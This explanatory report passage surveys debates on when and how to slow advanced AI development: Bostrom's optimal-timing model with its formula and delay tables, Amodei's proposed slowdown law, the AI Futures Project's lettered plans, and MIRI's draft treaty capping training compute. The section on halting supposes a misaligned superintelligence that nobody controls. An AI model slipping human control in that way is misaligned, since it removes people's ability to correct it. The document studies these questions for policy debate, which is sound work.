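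Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if we launch today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following delays.

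| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile. When it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough.

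The formula also gives the level of risk at which to launch, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which doesn't depend on the starting risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this means launching once the chance of killing everyone falls to about 19%. Another year of work would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to benefit from a successful launch. The gain and the loss from waiting are therefore about equal.

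Bostrom adds assumptions one after another. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% of the risk removed each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it rises to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. If each extra year also adds less value the longer people live, it rises to 8.4 years.

He favours moving fast and then pausing because he assumes that safety researchers will learn fastest just after the powerful system exists, when they can study the system itself and use it to help them. In his example, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. If the risk is 50% when the system is ready, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. The risk is then still about 26%, but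 another year of work would cut it by only about one percentage point.

Suppose the system would normally be ten years away, with safety improving by 5% a year until then. In the model, people alive today would do better to build it immediately, if they could, and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

When Bostrom includes tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, the best plan is to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when results are bad.

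The model favours speed largely because it counts only people who are alive today. A different goal would be to maximise humanity's chance of surviving. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and the risk from AI started at 50% and fell by 10% of its remaining level each year, similar reasoning would give a delay of about 38 years and a risk at launch of about 1%. The best delay also depends heavily on the ordinary death rate. If medicine made death as rare before the launch as after it, the best pause in Bostrom's example with fast early progress would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3.

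In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The description fits Bostrom's advice about reaching AGI better than his advice about what to do afterwards. Bostrom says his model doesn't support any particular policy, because nobody can simply set the date. A badly designed pause could drive research into secret projects, or let better chips and methods build up until progress resumed explosively.

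Even the 1.3-year pause in this model is longer than a leader's current head start. It is about two to five times as long as China's measured lag, and the gaps between American companies are much shorter. If only one developer followed Bostrom's advice, its rivals would probably overtake it before the pause ended, so it would need them to pause too.

### The dispute over slowing down together

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps towards a shared slowdown. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with roughly an employee's access, so that outsiders could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on their speed, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first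 step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

In November he outlined a law based on five principles, which Lotz lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is his waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. The government could also block a model's release, or even a company's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

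Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had backed the September proposal. But Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be using regulation to protect themselves. Small newcomers could find testing and auditing harder to afford. The waiting period supports his charge less, since it would mainly slow companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic.

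Others doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. In June, the company suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He reasoned that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely.

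The AI Futures Project supports much of the proposed law but thinks it is far too weak. Lifland expects safety to take many years and says America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a purely American slowdown would end too early, however well the companies used it. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would be enough, America might get most of that time by slowing within its lead and tightening controls on chips, but no domestic law can provide enough time if Lifland is right.

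Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Officials can check whether companies comply with a cap by looking at how they use their chips, but judging whether a model is safe enough depends on risk assessment, a science that is still immature.

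Lifland thinks America should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The possible outcomes match a set of lettered plans. The times for Plans A to C are the ones Greenblatt assumed in 2025.

| Plan | What happens | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down together | about 10 years |
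| B | Talks fail, so America goes as slowly as it can without losing to China, and tries to slow China too | 1 to 3 years |
| C | Governments do little, but the leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | The company won't slow down much, and a small group of its staff does what it can | very little |
| S | Countries agree to stop advancing towards superintelligence | possibly decades |

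The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. One reader objected that it assumes political leaders will adopt the AI safety community's view that AI policy and rivalry with China are inseparable. The reader also thought a government that accepted this view would be more likely to take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands.

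Pausing before there is an agreement is risky. If America stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to MIRI's researchers. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years, from 1981 to 1987, to negotiate their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Unless talks on AI went much faster, America would have to choose between losing its lead and resuming without a deal. Lifland proposes falling back on Plan B in that case, but the pause would already have used up some of the lead that Plan B depends on. America would lose less of its lead if Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models.

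### An agreement to stop

Plan S is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). They want a halt that could last for decades. They argue mainly that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so we should prepare for it to take a long time. They add that the nuclear industry, for example, already takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction.

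The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total would be illegal, those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

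Inspectors would also find and monitor the world's AI chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the illegal level.

That protection would weaken quickly if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in less than three months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and they propose using interviews, whistleblowers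 and intelligence agencies to detect violations. Countries that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then more direct efforts to disrupt their projects.

Members might lift the ban once alignment researchers had spent years solving problems and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Members would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it.

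Bostrom wants to reach AGI before pausing because he thinks researchers will learn most from the real system. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers could pass the safe stopping point without noticing. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who might run it, which is much harder than controlling a few large training runs. Nor do they expect early AGI to make a late pause work, since a system weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve alignment, and a stronger one may be too dangerous to use.

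The strongest objection to a halt is that it removes the head start that might protect people if the halt fails. Suppose a secret project keeps going while every other developer stops. Law-abiding countries start with a large advantage in chips, but their lead in research shrinks every month. The proposal accepts that leaders might eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. It lets countries keep their chips for useful work, which makes it easier to restart quickly. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose more of AI's benefits.

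A halt would also require a powerful enforcement system. Bostrom warns that this could lead towards global totalitarianism, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. To limit abuse by enforcers, they propose narrowing inspectors' authority and giving several countries a say over it. The comparison depends partly on how likely a superintelligence is to be misaligned, since nobody would then control it.

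### What governments have done so far

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Governments have since taken much smaller steps.

Lotz notes that US states have led the regulation of AI while politicians in Washington argue about whether federal law should override them. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast they can improve their models.

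The federal government has intervened more directly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest leading models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order may make it harder for foreign rivals to copy a model, but it gives safety researchers no extra time before the next model.

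The White House has since moved a little closer to pacing. Its Accord on Super Intelligence supports evaluators inside companies, as Amodei had proposed. In September the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not require either country to let the other inspect its chips or know how fast its models were improving.
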